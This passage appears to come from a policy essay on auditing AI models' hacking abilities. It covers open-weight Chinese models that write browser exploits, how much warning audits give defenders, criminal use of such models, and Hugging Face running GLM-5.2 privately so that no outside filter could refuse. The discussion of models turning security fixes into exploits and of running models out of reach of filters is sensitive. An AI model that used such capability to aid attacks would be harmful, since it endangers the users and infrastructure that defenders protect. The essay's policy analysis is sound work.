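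Events in 2026 give this argument some support. In July the leading American models wrote full exploits for about half of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while K3 and GLM-5.2 wrote none. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The two tests used different browsers and may not be equally hard. Still, the July results for the American models gave reason to expect that a downloadable model would write working browser exploits before long, and a browser maker could have used the time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

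A slow audit also shortens the warning it gives. If auditers report what a model can do d months after it is finished, and a rival independently matches it after L months, defenders have L − d months to prepare. With a four-month lag and a three-month audit, they would have one month. If auditors worked during training and reported a month before the model was finished, defenders would have five. A quick audit that runs alongside development should therefore suit both people who worry about competitiveness and people who want a warning.

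UK AISI and CAISI can already measure the abilities of released American models with the developers' cooperation. An auditor with access to a company's unreleased models could see a new ability earlier, perhaps months before any customer, and could also check that the developer had not held back an alarming result. But early warning is only useful if defenders receive it, and the Illinois law lets companies publish a redacted report. A law meant to warn defenders would need a confidential channel to the companies that run browsers, banks and power grids.

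Open-weight models may not stay the same distance behind closed ones. UK AISI says its estimate of the gap does not predict whether they will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On the usual schedule, a downloadable model of that strength would have appeared between August and November. GLM-5.3 seems to have fallen somewhat short, and Moonshot and Tencent have since deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of their newest models. An audit of an American model can show what is possible, but a Chinese developer may decide not to release a model with the same abilities.

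### Attackers and defenders who already use these models

The attacks in 14 countries that CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 and the break-ins at South Korean financial companies show that criminals do use Chinese models. Ding and Anderson explain that open-weight models attract hackers because hackers can run them privately and change their settings. Neither case shows how much the models helped or that the hackers needed a Chinese model in particular. Measuring the help would require knowing what the same hackers could have done with an older model or ordinary hacking tools.

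The best-known defensive use comes from the same month as K3. Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers, it could give the model stolen passwords and attack code without sending them to another company, and no outside filter could refuse the request.

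Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concludes that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both have a point, and which view applies depends largely on who is defending. Hugging Face has some of the world's best AI engineers, while a hospital with two IT staff would get much less out of GLM-5.2 and would benefit more from the months of warning.

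Amodei says that whether openness helps defenders more than attackers should be tested rather than assumed. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and denies that Anthropic has ever asked for a general ban on open-weight models. In principle, his proposal would remove the unfairness that opponents of domestic audits complain about. It would also favour Anthropic, which already has a large safety staff. A government would still have to get Moonshot to cooperate or test the company's models itself.

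*Red Lines* asks the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. That deadline is very ambitious, since CAISI and UK AISI needed a week to test K3 and covered only hacking. Testers could meet it more easily if they had already worked out which abilities to look for, and how to measure them, by testing an American model several months earlier.
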